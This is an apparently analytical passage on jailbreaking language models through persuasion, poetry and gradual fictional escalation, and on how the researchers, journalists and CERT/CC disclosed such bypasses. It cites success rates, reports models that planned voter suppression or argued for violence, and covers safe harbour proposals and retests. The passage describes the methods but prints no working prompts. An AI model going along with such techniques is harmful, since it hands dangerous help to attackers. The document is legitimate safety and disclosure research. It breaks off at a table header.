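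A defender of the parahuman account could reply that this distinction matters little. "Parahuman" describes behaviour without human experience behind it, and a chat model is arguably always playing a character, the helpful assistant. If that character gives in to flattery in ordinary conversation, the prediction holds whatever the mechanism. The distinction does matter if the effect appears only in fiction, because developers could then focus on how models handle fictional scenes.

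### Repetition and wording

The words in a persuasive prompt might also move a model regardless of their social meaning. Hu and Qu (2026) tested this in *Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker* by keeping the claim and removing the person who made it. Six small open models answered multiple-choice questions, saw a few inserted lines, and answered again. They then counted how many correct answers turned wrong.

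| Inserted text | Correct answers that turned wrong |
|---|---|
| A request to double-check | 10.3% |
| Six neutral reminders | 19.7% |
| A wrong answer repeated six times, no speaker | 66.5% |
| The same answer from numbered people | 57.4% |
| The same answer from named peers | 66.8% |
| The same answer from a panel of experts | 79.4% |

Most of the apparent conformity occurred even without other people to conform to. The expert panel added 13 points, but merely labelling the lines as people's answers lowered the conformity rate. Presenting the wrong answer as a retrieved reference, with no person involved, raised the rate to 80.4%. The models seem to have responded mainly to an assertion, and more strongly when it looked like evidence.

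These were small models, and they were answering factual questions, not deciding whether to refuse. Still, the persuasion experiments lack the controls this design has. A parahuman effect should shrink when the cue loses its social meaning but the rest of the text stays the same, and it should survive many paraphrases of the same cue. *A Cue's Hidden Price* (2026), on AI shopping agents, adds another check by comparing two neutral sentences, neither of which should have an advantage. A similar check on refusals would show how much compliance varies when neither prompt contains persuasion. The wide gaps between the Wharton controls suggest that it could vary a lot.

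Rajasekaran and Vasileiou tested six much newer models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on a harmless task adapted from Solomon Asch's conformity experiments of the 1950s. Each model filled a blank in a sentence 100 times, which showed the words it favoured. It then chose between words, first alone and then after reading that up to ten other participants had all picked the one it chose less often. With ten participants, models chose that word 49 percentage points more often if they already used it some of the time, 30 points more often if it was an unused word of similar meaning, and no more often if it clearly changed the meaning.

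That zero is an important difference from people. Asch's volunteers, who were judging the lengths of lines, went along with a plainly wrong majority about 32% of the time, a figure that *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026) uses as its human benchmark. The newer models shifted only between answers that were already close to their own. Rajasekaran and Vasileiou did not test a version without speakers, so even this shift may be partly due to repetition.

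If refusals work the same way, persuasion should have the most effect on requests that a model already answers inconsistently, and those are the requests the Wharton team selected in 2026. But in at least one counterexample, from 2025, the commitment prompt took GPT-4o mini from almost never answering the lidocaine request to always answering it.

### The same technique on people and models

Meincke and colleagues tested only models, so their comparison with people relies on older research. Jordan makes that comparison in more detail. In people, the door-in-the-face effect is reliable but small across many studies. It requires both requests to come in the same interaction without a delay, works best for good causes, and backfires when the opening request is excessive. In models, even the direction of the effect varied, depending mostly on which company's model family was tested.

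People who recognise the technique may resist it. Such recognition does not obviously explain the models' reversals, because none of the 5,400 replies in Jordan's main door-in-the-face condition mentioned a persuasion tactic, though the models' hidden reasoning might have.

The models reproduced one part of the human effect, though not its overall direction. All nine complied more often after refusing a larger version of the same request than after refusing something unrelated. The difference ranged from 0.7 to 22.8 points and was significant on seven models. In the original human experiment, too, the smaller request had to look like a concession for the effect to occur.

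Tactics may also matter less than the choice of model. *SycoEval-EM* (2026) put 19 models in the role of emergency doctors and had simulated patients press them to depart from clinical guidelines. No persuasion tactic differed significantly from the reference tactic, while differences between models accounted for about 64% of the remaining variation. A general readiness to give in would be a simpler explanation than seven distinct human principles.

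None of these studies reran the Wharton prompts, so they test the broader idea and do not replicate the result. The commitment effect has the most independent support. Jordan cites earlier jailbreak studies in which moving gradually from innocent to harmful requests succeeded in 84% to 94% of attempts on average. But such escalation also fills the conversation with examples of compliance, and a model might continue that pattern without any social motive.

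### Looking inside the model

Interpretability could help where behaviour is ambiguous. Researchers look for a direction in a model's internal activity that corresponds to a behaviour, then "steer" the model by adding or subtracting that direction as it answers. If persuasion works through a single general susceptibility to social influence, steering along the same direction should change how the model responds to several kinds of influence.

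*Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) tested this with sycophancy about facts and sycophancy about opinions. In Google's Gemma-3-12B, the internal directions for the two were closely aligned (a similarity of 0.84, where 1 means identical), and either one could change both behaviours. In Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, the opinion direction changed opinion sycophancy by 59 points, while the factual direction changed it by only 19. Sycophancy that looks like a single trait in one model may therefore be two traits in another. From a preliminary analysis of a larger Llama model, Bito and colleagues similarly suggest that going along with a public vote and deferring to better-informed peers involve different internal mechanisms.

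Other work bears on particular steps of the argument. *How LLMs Are Persuaded* (2026) traces a model's switch from a correct answer to an incorrect one to a few attention heads, which carry information from one part of a text to another. *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* cites research that found directions for persona traits, including sycophancy, early in training on text. The same research showed that these directions could still steer the finished models. These findings are some of the better support for the first step of the parahuman account.

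*Verbalizing LLMs' assumptions to explain and control sycophancy* (2026) is relevant to the evidence explanation. It reports that steering a model along directions linked to its assumptions reduced its social sycophancy. It also cautions that those directions may only capture correlated features of the language, so the result does not prove that the model holds a particular assumption.

The same kind of experiment is still missing for persuasive requests for restricted help. A researcher could find how the model's internal activity differs between a persuasive prompt and its control, remove that difference, and check whether the increase in compliance disappears while the model still follows ordinary instructions. If one change removed the increase for flattery, authority and group identity alike, the parahuman account would look much stronger. The experiment would need open models, because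 outside researchers cannot inspect the internals of the closed ones that the Wharton team tested.

### Chatbots as therapy clients

In *When AI Takes the Couch* (2025, expanded July 2026), Khadangi, Marxen and colleagues used a different psychological probe. They gave ChatGPT, Grok and Gemini the role of therapy client, asked them open questions from a list meant for human patients, and gave them standard psychological questionnaires. The models described their training on text as a chaotic childhood, later training as punishment and safety testing as betrayal. Anthropic's Claude repeatedly declined the role and said it had no feelings.

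The researchers ran 525 sessions to find out where these stories came from. The therapy setting might prompt the models to play a role, the story might build on itself as the conversation goes on, or each model might have a stable tendency to describe itself this way. Starting a fresh chat for every question made little difference overall. First answers averaged 2.33 recurring themes with or without a continuing conversation, though later answers contained more of them when the conversation continued. The themes also appeared when the researchers replaced therapy with a performance review. Khadangi and colleagues concluded that the models have a stable "alignment conflict schema". They use the term for a pattern in the output and make no claim about consciousness or suffering.

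In 100 of the 525 sessions, the researchers varied the interviewer's manner and gave the models the GAD-7, a seven-question anxiety test scored from 0 to 21. A score of 13 would count as moderate anxiety in a person. The models averaged 13.1 with a warm therapist and 14.0 with one who reframed each answer, as in cognitive therapy. They averaged 0.04 with a neutral interviewer and zero with an emotionally distant one.

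A score that depends this heavily on the interviewer is hard to treat as a measure of an inner condition. The models also identified the questionnaire in all 100 sessions, so they could have given answers that fit the role they were playing. Presentation also affected scores in earlier tests, where most versions of ChatGPT scored zero after seeing the whole questionnaire at once. Claude's denials are just as hard to interpret, because a developer can train a model to deny having feelings or to go along with a role.

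The recurring themes are ambiguous because companies really do train, test, restrict and replace these models, and the models have learned this from public text. A chatbot asked about its past or the people who evaluate it has little other material to draw on. Khadangi and colleagues propose giving a model a different identity, which would be a useful next test. If the same stories appeared under any identity, they would look more like a common script about AI than a fact about one model.

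The paper says that a therapy role script cannot explain the results, but its own summary of ten tests marks three as consistent with role play, seven as mixed, and none as inconsistent. The effect of warmth also varied. A warm interviewer drew out more of the themes than a neutral one in the anxiety experiment but, if anything, slightly fewer in an earlier experiment.

*Researchers put ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok on the therapist's couch* (Dolan, 2026) reported the distressed stories as a potential risk for people who seek mental health support from chatbots. That risk exists whether or not the models feel anything, because a vulnerable user may believe the stories. For the study of persuasion, the anxiety scores are more informative than the stories because they show that an interviewer's manner can greatly change a model's answers. The researchers found this without asking for anything dangerous.

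### Harmless test requests

Much of this evidence comes from questions about fruit, missing words and feelings. Even a study of refusals doesn't necessarily need a dangerous request, because models also refuse harmless ones. In the 2025 Wharton study, persuasion had almost the same effect on the insult request as on the drug request, so the insult request would have been enough to show whether social cues affect GPT-4o mini's refusals. Insults are also easier to grade than synthesis instructions, which only a chemist can check.

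Jordan's results show a limit to this argument. Opus 5 became much more willing to give a negative opinion about an institution after it had refused a more extreme version of the request. But when Jordan tried the same technique on public benchmark requests that Opus 5 had refused, compliance fell by 13.3 points. Someone who had tested only the opinion questions would have wrongly expected it to rise.

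Jordan attributes much of this to what the request would produce. Most benchmark requests would produce something usable, while the opinion questions would produce only a judgement. Jordan rewrote 265 of the refused requests as requests for an explanation of the same topic, and models then answered 263 of them on all four attempts. In a separate test on six models, the technique raised compliance by 20.5 points when the answer would be only an opinion or explanation, and lowered it by 11.7 points when the answer would be usable. That test ran each request only once per condition, so Jordan relies on the direction of these effects, not their exact size.

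The reason for a refusal probably matters too. Most refusals of the opinion questions were about what the model could know or fairly judge, and a model can drop such an objection without giving anyone a dangerous capability. Jordan also cites interpretability research in which refusal depended on a single internal direction, separate from the model's assessment of harm. A harmless request might therefore trigger a refusal without the judgement of harm that makes a serious refusal firm.

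A researcher could also tell a model never to name a certain fruit, then test whether flattery or authority gets it to break that rule. This would measure social influence on rule-following cleanly and safely. But the invented rule is a single instruction, whereas developers reinforce serious refusals over many rounds of training, so a cue that gets the model to name the fruit might have no effect on a request about a pathogen. Researchers have to test serious requests to learn how firmly a model refuses them, though a harmless version can first show which cues are worth trying.

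## Four decisions about what to make public

Anyone who tests serious requests will eventually find prompts that work and must then decide who gets to see them. Between 2024 and 2026, four people or groups made that decision differently. Zeng and colleagues compiled the taxonomy of 40 persuasion techniques. Icaro Lab, an Italian research group, put harmful requests into verse. Transformer, a news publication about AI, talked Claude into planning election interference. Since 2025, David Kuszmar, a security researcher, has been reporting bypasses that work on many companies' models.

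| Finder | Made public | Held back | Told beforehand | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zeng and colleagues, 2024 | Taxonomy, results, defences | The program that wrote the prompts, and its code | Meta and OpenAI | None mentioned |
| Icaro Lab, 2025 | The idea, success rates, one harmless poem | The working poems | All nine companies tested | Anthropic said it was reviewing the findings |
| Transformer, 2026 | Course of the conversation, parts of the output | The exact prompts | Anthropic, apparently when asking for comment | A reference to its usage policy |
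| Kuszmar, 2025 and 2026 | General descriptions | The exact prompts, in the official notice | Seven companies, through CERT/CC | A statement from DeepSeek; "resolved" from Anthropic |

All four methods use ordinary language and take about a sentence to describe, so the people who found them could not publish their results without revealing much of the method.

### The persuasion taxonomy of 2024

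Zeng and colleagues said that sharing their findings in full was crucial despite the risks. A Reddit user had already tried persuasion on a language model, so staying silent would not have kept the idea from attackers, and the researchers thought the weakness urgently needed systematic study. They also considered a mass attack unlikely. They argued that most people find persuasion hard, and that someone without training would struggle to rewrite harmful requests in large numbers, even with the taxonomy.

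They withheld the language model they had trained to turn a plain harmful request into a persuasive one, along with the related code. Only approved researchers could get the details of the model's training.

Their argument about difficulty is in slight tension with their concern that everyday users might get past a model's refusals without much computing power. The two claims are compatible if the difficulty is one of volume, since almost anyone can try one persuasive message but few people can write hundreds of good ones. Zeng and colleagues published the idea but withheld the program, which removed that obstacle and had produced the success rate above 92%.

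That was a reasonable place to draw the line in early 2024. It probably protects less now, because chat models have become much better writers. Someone who wants persuasive text no longer needs a specially trained program.

Zeng and colleagues warned Meta and OpenAI before publication, and suggested that the prompts in the paper might no longer work as a result. The warning was more useful to OpenAI, which runs its models on its own servers and can change them for every user at once. Meta had released Llama 2, the model of theirs that was tested, for anyone to download, so it could improve later versions but could not recall existing copies.

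Zeng and colleagues mention no warning to Anthropic, presumably because Claude had resisted their prompts, and none to developers whose models they had not tested. For those developers, the useful part of the paper was the two defences it proposed: new standing instructions for the model, and a method that summarises a request before the model answers it. Zeng and colleagues reported promising results for both, and developers could try them without seeing the withheld program.

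### The poems that Icaro Lab withheld

Icaro Lab is a joint project of Sapienza University of Rome and DexAI, a company that evaluates AI safety. On 20 November 2025 it published *Adversarial Poetry as a Universal Single-Turn Jailbreak Mechanism in Large Language Models*. The lab rewrote harmful requests as poems. This method raises the same publication problem as persuasion, because it needs no code or technical knowledge. It is not persuasion in Cialdini's sense, though, since the poems contain no appeal to authority or friendship.

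The researchers wrote 20 poems by hand, in Italian and English, and tried them on 25 models from nine companies. The models gave harmful answers to 62% of them, according to eWEEK's *AI's Safety Barriers Undermined by Poetic Jailbreaks* (2025). They then used AI to turn 1,200 prompts from a standard safety benchmark into verse, and those poems succeeded about 43% of the time. Verse raised the success rate on the benchmark fivefold compared with prose, according to Bertuzzi's *AI models' safety features can be circumvented with poetry, research finds* (2025).

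Icaro Lab released one harmless poem, about baking, to show the style. In an interview for WIRED's *Poems Can Trick AI Into Helping You Make a Nuclear Weapon* (2025), the researchers said the working ones were too dangerous to share. They said they were being cautious because the method was "probably easier than one might think". Piercosma Bisconti, who led the study, said he and the five colleagues who worked on the poems with him were bad poets. His co-author Federico Pierucci made the same point in DW's *AI language models duped by poems* (2025), adding that better poets might have succeeded every time.

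Withholding the poems keeps back the tested wording, but anyone who has read the title already has the idea. With the published set, an attacker could paste in whichever poem had worked on a given model. Without it, they must write a poem, try it and probably try again. That extra work might stop someone acting on impulse, but it would not delay a persistent attacker for long. The automated results make the obstacle look smaller still, since an attacker who can have a machine write the verse has little need of the 20 best examples.

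A better reason for keeping the poems private may be that they contain requests on subjects such as weapons, self-harm and child sexual exploitation. Readers can understand the finding without seeing these requests.

The researchers could have hidden more by choosing a vaguer title, perhaps one about changes of style, or by delaying the paper. A vague title would have slowed imitators a little, but it would also have made the paper less useful to developers who had ignored the private warning and had only the published version.

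Secrecy makes the result harder to check. WIRED reported that the method worked to some degree on all 25 models, while eWEEK reported that OpenAI's GPT-5 nano refused all 20 handwritten poems and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro answered every one. Both reports can be right if GPT-5 nano complied with some of the machine-written poems. Bertuzzi said the curated poems succeeded roughly 90% of the time, but the study's average was 62%, and the researchers described 90% as the upper end on frontier models.

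It is also unclear why the poems work. Pierucci told DW that the team did not yet know whether the verse, the rhyme or the metaphor was responsible, and that fairy tales might work too. A psychologist would want to compare each poem with an equally indirect passage of prose. Other researchers cannot make that comparison without the poems, so they have to start again by writing their own.

Before publishing, the researchers contacted all nine companies whose models they had tested. Bisconti said that only Anthropic replied, to say that it was reviewing the findings. Such a poor response matters more when researchers withhold material from publication. If they described their results in the first message and shared the poems only with companies that replied, the other eight may have learned no more than the public did.

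Publicity drew a little more response. According to Bisconti, Google had not answered the private warning. It also had no immediate response for Bertuzzi on the day of publication, but by 1 December eWEEK had quoted Helen King, Google DeepMind's vice-president of responsibility, as saying that the company was updating its filters to "look past the artistic nature of content". Meta declined to comment. One such statement is thin evidence, but it suggests that a company may explain itself to reporters even when it has not done so to researchers.

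The researchers also argued that their results showed leading companies falling short of the European Union's AI Act and its accompanying voluntary code. The Act's rules for general-purpose models had applied since August 2025, but Bertuzzi pointed out that the European Commission could not enforce them until August 2026. An official who wanted to act on the researchers' claim would have to see the poems, so anyone who withholds prompts from the public still needs a safe way to give them to a regulator.

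Icaro Lab also planned a public challenge in which experienced poets would write better attacks. Inviting strangers to write more attacks is hard to reconcile with calling them too dangerous to share. The challenge could still make sense if the entries went only to the lab and the developers.

### Transformer's conversation with Claude

On 21 October 2026, less than two weeks before the US midterm elections, the journalist Stokel-Walker (2026) reported in *Claude will tell you how to manipulate an election* that Claude Opus 4.6 had written an 11-page plan for discouraging Americans from voting. The plan described a social media operation run through fake accounts, with staffing needs, target cities and an estimate of the risk of detection. The method was a conversation of nearly 50,000 words over several days that moved gradually from fiction to the real election.

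The idea came from an anonymous source, who had earlier got Claude to write sexual content that the company's guidelines would ordinarily rule out. Transformer then used the same techniques on a separate account and got a similar result. This modest check was worthwhile because it showed that the outcome did not depend on the source's own account or skill. Two successes are not enough to estimate how often Claude complies, however, and few casual users would keep going for 50,000 words.

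Stokel-Walker withheld the exact prompts to make the process harder to repeat, but the article describes where the conversation began and how it developed, and it quotes from the plan. In a single-message attack, the exact wording is most of what an attacker needs. In a conversation that lasts several days, each message has to respond to what the model has just written, so an imitator would get less use from the old transcript and more from knowing the general direction. Withholding the prompts while describing the direction therefore protects less here than it would have for the Wharton team's single-message prompts.

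In return, the public got several things that a private report could not have provided. Anthropic had said in April that two other models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7, responded appropriately in 90% and 94% of its tests with simulated influence operations, which, like the experiment, ran over many turns. Stokel-Walker said the figures are not directly comparable with the experiment because Opus 4.6 is an older model, but paying customers could still use it. A company that receives a private report about an old model can reply that the new one does better, and the matter may end there, even though customers and voters have reason to care about every model still on sale.

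A success rate of 94% also means that the model did not respond appropriately in about one test in 17. An 11-page plan shows what the user came away with, which the percentage does not, and a reader with no technical background can judge it.

The timing is harder to assess. Under coordinated disclosure, publication usually waits for a fix, but the election would have come before one. Publishing in October informed voters and election officials while they could still use the information. It also left Anthropic very little time to change anything and showed potential imitators what was possible while they could still act on it.

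It is also unclear from the article how much the plan would have helped anyone. As Stokel-Walker recounts, Russian operatives were using fake social media accounts in 2016, long before chat models existed. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that it had disrupted a commercial influence operation that used Claude to write for around 70 fraudulent news outlets, with more than 250 fake accounts commenting on the results. People who run such operations already know how to plan one, so they may gain more from a model that writes the articles than from one that drafts the strategy. A newcomer might still find the strategy useful.

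Anthropic's spokesperson responded that the company's usage policy prohibits election-related abuse, including using Claude to run deceptive political campaigns. The policy gives the company grounds for closing an account, but it does not cover what the model does when a user ignores it, which was the article's concern.

### Inception and the label "resolved"

Kuszmar took the route closest to ordinary software practice. He reported a bypass named Inception, which draws the model into fiction, and the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) notified the companies. CERT/CC then published *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (2025), which describes Inception and a second bypass, found by Jacob Liddle, in general terms and includes no prompts.

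Inception worked with almost the same wording on eight companies' services, including ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. CERT/CC rated the two bypasses as low in severity on their own, but considered the risk greater because so many products shared them. This is a good argument for reporting through an intermediary, since a finder who tells only the company whose model they tested leaves the others exposed, and telling all eight means following eight sets of rules.

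According to the notice, CERT/CC notified Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Mistral and OpenAI on 6 March 2025, Meta on 18 March and X on 8 April. It published the notice on 25 April, which gave the first five companies 50 days and X only 17. Of the seven companies, the notice records a statement only from DeepSeek, which thanked CERT/CC, called the problem a traditional jailbreak and not a flaw in the system's architecture, and promised further improvements.

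According to the same notice, various affected companies had provided statements and altered their services to prevent the bypass. This is hard to reconcile with the list, which contains only one statement. Some companies may have replied without agreeing to publication, or changed their services without submitting a formal statement. Readers cannot tell from the notice which services had changed.

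Kuszmar went public under his own name in the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum on 14 July 2026. In *How I Turned AI to the Dark Side* (Kuszmar, 2026), he described several weaknesses shared by nearly all major language models. He called for slower deployment, more openness from companies and large-scale safety research before society relies on these systems any further. By then his findings were in the official record beyond Inception, since CERT/CC's *ChatGPT-4o contains security bypass vulnerability* cites the IEEE Spectrum article.

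In December, a researcher complained that Anthropic had not answered his emails reporting ways past Claude's guardrails. According to iGuRu.gr's *Anthropic* (2026), an article on a Greek technology site, he had worked with the CERT team at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute and had found seven ways past the guardrails of large language models. Two worked on Claude, and he reported them to Anthropic, which marked them "resolved". A few days before Anthropic first sold shares to the public in November, he tried Inception again and found that exactly the same prompts still worked. The researcher is almost certainly Kuszmar, whom CERT/CC credits with Inception.

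The account is secondhand and gives one side of the dispute. The only answer it attributes to Anthropic is the word "resolved", which may mean that Anthropic fixed the problem in the model it was offering at the time, or that it closed the report as out of scope. The answers Claude gave in November may also have been less harmful than those it gave in 2025. Settling this would require the model version, the number of attempts and an assessment of the answers.

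Even so, the complaint points to a plausible kind of failure. Anthropic released several new models in the roughly 20 months between CERT/CC's first notice and the new test, and training one model to resist a prompt does not guarantee that the next one will. A company can guard against this by keeping every reported prompt and testing each new model on all of them before release. According to iGuRu.gr, the researcher thinks even the most basic blacklist should have stopped the bypass. That is true of the identical prompts, but a blacklist would not stop a reworded version. If he is right about what happened, Anthropic could have caught the bypass without any advance in safety research.

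His complaint also has to be reconciled with strong results from Anthropic's own testing. CNAS (2026), a report from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, says that by January 2026 testers had spent more than 1,700 hours attacking Anthropic's defensive method. In 198,000 attempts, they found no universal jailbreak, though they did find narrower ones. His complaint is consistent with these results if Inception counts as one of the narrower jailbreaks, or if it worked on subjects that the tested defences did not cover.

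The researcher connects the unanswered reports to incidents in which Claude agents entered outside computer systems. That link needs more support, because an agent can overstep its instructions without anybody trying to jailbreak it.

### When a developer does not answer

A finder cannot easily tell why a company is silent. The company may have fixed the problem without writing back, it may regard jailbreaks as outside its programme, as Google does, or it may have no one to read the report. The last is quite possible, given how many companies Piao and colleagues found had no public channel. The reason matters because a finder can safely publish if the report led to a fix, but should try another route first if no one read it.

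Testing the method again is the most direct way to find out. If it no longer works, the finder can publish with less worry. If it still works, the finder knows the weakness remains but not whether the company is working on it.

An intermediary such as CERT/CC sets a publication date and publishes whether or not the companies have replied, so a company cannot prevent publication by ignoring its email. It also creates a record that does not depend on the finder's word. Anyone can look up that Anthropic was notified of Inception on 6 March 2025, but the later emails are known only from the person who says he sent them.

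A finder can also announce that a weakness persists without publishing the prompts, as the December complaint appears to do. This puts pressure on the company and gives attackers little new information, but readers must take the claim on trust. Transformer's investigation suggests that independent replication could help. An anonymous source had the technique, and Transformer, with its own reputation at stake, repeated it on a fresh account and published the result without the prompts. A university laboratory or government institute could do the same for a finder whose reports go unanswered, and could run enough trials to estimate how often the technique works.

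Who finds a bypass seems to matter too. Kuszmar and Icaro Lab struggled to get replies, while Amazon's report of a bypass in Fable 5 was followed by a government order in June 2026. An independent researcher has fewer contacts, though these are only three cases and the bypasses differed.

Silence may also affect people who have not yet reported anything. Some people who discover a new jailbreak keep it secret so that companies will not block it before they can use it, according to The Star's *Why AI safety controls are not very effective* (2026). A quicker reply would not change their minds. Others would report a bypass if they thought somebody would read the message and nobody would punish them for the testing. The best-known proposal for reform addresses this fear of punishment.

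### Safe harbour and standard flaw reports

Testing a model's guardrails usually means breaking the developer's terms of service. Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024), in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, argued that this deters useful research because researchers fear that a company will suspend their accounts or sue them. Some companies offered special access to selected researchers, but Longpre and colleagues considered this a poor substitute because it reached too narrow a group, came with too little funding and let companies choose who tested their models.

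They asked developers for two commitments. A legal safe harbour is a promise not to sue people who do safety research in good faith and follow sensible rules for disclosing what they find. A technical safe harbour is a promise not to suspend their accounts for the same work. The technical promise may matter more, because a company can close an account in seconds without a lawyer, and a researcher who loses access halfway through a study can't finish it.

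A safe harbour need not depend on what anyone types into a chat window. This matters because attackers would claim to be safety researchers, and such a false claim is itself a way of trying to persuade a model. Longpre and colleagues suggested that universities or other trusted bodies could help vet researchers, and that companies should let people appeal against a suspension. The model could go on refusing as before, and the company would change only how it treats the person afterwards.

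This would suit academics like Zeng and colleagues better than it would suit Transformer. On most views, a journalist who publishes two weeks before an election is acting in the public interest, but the journalist has not followed a disclosure process that a company would recognise. An anonymous source with a record of producing forbidden sexual content would be even harder to cover.

A safe harbour also doesn't make a company reply. The follow-up paper, *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre and colleagues, 2025), made three proposals that came closer to addressing that problem. People who find flaws would report them on a standard form and follow agreed rules of conduct. Developers would run disclosure programmes with a broad scope and a legal safe harbour. A shared system would pass each report to everyone the flaw might affect, because a jailbreak that works on one company's model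 often works on others.

The third proposal fits Inception closely, since eight companies had the same weakness. The first would particularly help with persuasion, because a persuasive prompt may work on one attempt and fail on the next. A developer learns very little from a report that simply calls such a prompt a working bypass. A useful form would include the exact model version, the number of attempts, the compliance rate, and the rate for the same request without the persuasion. With those four items on file from 2025, Anthropic and Kuszmar could have compared equivalent measurements in November 2026.

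Parts of these proposals now exist. CNAS reports that developers have paid outside researchers through bug bounties and have let the UK AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, test models before release. In January 2026 HackerOne, which runs bounty programmes for other companies, published a safe harbour statement that its customers can adopt to cover good-faith AI research. FLARE-AI, the reporting tool from July 2026, comes closest to the shared system because its reports enter CERT/CC's process. Anthropic and partner organisations have also drafted a severity scale that could give finders and companies a common measure.

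Reporting arrangements still offer the least coverage for the kinds of finding described here. Anthropic's channel that allows publication takes cybersecurity jailbreaks of Fable 5, so it might not have accepted a plan for discouraging voters or a request in verse for drugs. All of these arrangements are also voluntary, so a developer can still ignore a report.

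## Whether models improved after a weakness was published

The usual argument for publishing a weakness is that developers then fix it. Testing that argument requires publishing a finding and later retesting with the same method. FAR.AI, a non-profit research group in Berkeley, California, has done both. Its chief executive, Adam Gleave, also campaigns with Barton-Cooper for better reporting of jailbreaks, so the group has a position in this debate.

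FAR.AI's Attempt-to-Persuade Eval (APE) measures how often a model agrees to talk people into harmful things when openly asked to. In the Wharton experiments, researchers tried to persuade the model itself, so a model could do well on one test and badly on the other. APE is useful here because FAR.AI announced a weakness in August 2025 and tested the companies' newer models six months later.

### The first test

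Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2025), in *It's the Thought that Counts*, used 600 statements split equally among six categories: harmless facts, harmless opinions, controversial issues, conspiracy theories, statements that would weaken human control over AI, and "non-controversially harmful" acts. The last category covered violence, human trafficking, mass murder, torture and the sexual assault of minors.

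The model under test had to persuade a user of each statement. GPT-4o played the user, who initially disagreed, and also judged whether each message attempted to persuade. Counting attempts let the researchers cover subjects on which experiments with people would be unethical. This method does not show whether the messages would convince anyone, although even a low success rate would matter for terrorist recruitment.

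Three people checked a sample of GPT-4o's judgements, which matched their majority view 84% of the time overall and 77% of the time on the harmful acts. The sample excluded plain refusals because they were considered too easy to label, so accuracy over all replies is probably higher.

All ten models argued for the harmless statements every time, but they varied a great deal on the harmful acts. Claude 3.5 Haiku, Claude 4 Sonnet and a small Llama model refused nearly everything in several subcategories, while GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash tried to persuade the user in most cases.

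### The retest

*Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, February 2026) reported results for a newer model from each of three companies.

| Company | Model | Tested | Attempts on the harmful acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4 | 2025 | About 30% |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.5 | 2026 | Near zero |
| OpenAI | GPT-4o | 2025 | More than half |
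| OpenAI | GPT-4.1 | 2025 | Over 15% on violence, none on trafficking |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.1 | 2026 | Near zero |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2025 | More than half, or 35% in the 2026 comparison |
| Google | Gemini 3 Pro | 2026 | Almost all |

GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 also refused 15% to 20% of the requests about conspiracies and human control, whereas earlier models had refused few or none. Gemini 3 Pro complied with requests for every kind of harmful act without a jailbreak. Among the models from 2025, only Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o mini had complied more often.

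Google changed Gemini 2.5 Pro several times during the year, so the two figures for it probably come from different versions. The size of the reversal therefore depends on which version is the baseline.

The result also depends on the settings. With Gemini 3 Pro's reasoning set to low, the rate was about 90%, but with reasoning set to high it was about 25%, below the 35% for its predecessor, so Google's model may not have gotten worse in every configuration. The prompt mattered less. Without the two sentences that presented the task as research and urged the model to try hard, Gemini 3 Pro still made an attempt 75% of the time. The evidence for a gap between companies is much stronger, because GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 stayed at about zero whatever their reasoning setting.

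### What else could explain the improvement

OpenAI's and Anthropic's models improved after FAR.AI published its findings, but they were already improving. In the original test, GPT-4.1 complied much less often than GPT-4o. Claude 4 Sonnet, which Anthropic sold alongside the more compliant Claude Opus 4, refused most of these requests, so Anthropic evidently knew how to train a model to refuse them. Both companies could have reached near-zero compliance by continuing what they were doing.

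They were also getting private advice. Burges Salmon, a British law firm, summarised the companies' accounts of testing by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and its American counterpart. By its summary, the two institutes attacked several versions of the classifiers on Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, and Anthropic changed the system's architecture in response. The American institute also found two flaws in OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent, which OpenAI fixed within one business day. None of this testing concerned persuasion on extreme topics, but a company that strengthens its refusals generally may improve on APE without having read about it.

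The models also changed. GPT-5.1 has different training data from GPT-4o and adds a reasoning stage, and either difference could have altered its answers. The smaller lift in the second Wharton study is ambiguous for the same reason.

The most direct evidence of a company responding to FAR.AI comes from Google, which seems to have acted on a private report rather than on publication. *Frontier LLMs Attempt to Persuade into Harmful Topics* (2025), the post that announced the results on 20 August, says that FAR.AI had told Google and that Google quickly began work. By then, the latest version of Gemini 2.5 was more than 50 percentage points less willing to argue for extreme positions, so the drop cannot have been a reaction to the announcement.

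Even the private report may not have caused the improvement. When Kowal and colleagues later compared a year of Gemini Pro releases in order, they found that the rate swung widely from one release to the next with no overall trend. A 50-point fall between two versions could have been one of those swings. If Google did fix the problem deliberately, the fix apparently did not carry over to Gemini 3 Pro. Similarly, the Inception bypass reportedly worked again on a later Claude.

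Google probably did not lack information either. It had FAR.AI's warning, the published test and its own safety report on Gemini 3 Pro, which also found the model more prone to manipulate than earlier models. Google wrote that it had seen no evidence that this made the model more effective at manipulation. Kowal and colleagues replied that Google's error bars were too wide to settle the matter, and that its average results pointed towards greater effectiveness.

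A better test of publication's effect would compare weaknesses that researchers published with similar ones they reported only privately, at the same companies and over the same period. It would also need to test models on new statements, because FAR.AI has released APE's topics and code, and a company could train a model to refuse those 600 statements without making it less willing to argue for others. There is no sign that OpenAI or Anthropic did this, but a retest on the original list cannot rule it out.

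The case does support a more modest benefit of publication. Anyone can run APE on a new release, and Google's customers now know that Gemini 3 Pro behaved very differently from its rivals. If the test had been private, FAR.AI could have repeated it just as easily, but nobody else could have checked the result.

### Public techniques that still work

For a later and broader FAR.AI project, *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), Timm, Struppek and colleagues gathered 67 jailbreak techniques, mostly from research papers, code repositories and online forums. A few of the techniques use persuasion, such as appeals to false authority. They combined the techniques into 1,500 attacks and ran them in July 2026 against four companies' leading models, with requests about cyberattacks and about chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons. They called an attack universal if it worked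 on at least 75% of the requests in one of five subject areas.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks in 1,000 random combinations | In 500 chosen by an expert | Estimated cost of finding one at random |
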